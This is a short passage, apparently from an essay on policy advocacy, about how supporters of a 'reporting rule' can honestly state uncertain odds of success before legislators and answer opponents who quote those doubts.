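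None of these experiments involved legislators, or an opponent who quotes the advocate's doubts in a hostile speech. An opponent of the reporting rule could effectively say, "Even its supporters give it a 40% chance." The best reply is probably to ask the opponent for a number too, since the case for doing nothing also depends on conjectures. Advocates can also be confident about a recommendation while tentative about the claims behind it. A cheap rule that a legislature can easily repeal may be worth adopting even if it will probably fail, so an advocate can honestly say, "We are sure this is worth trying for two years, and here is what would make us stop."
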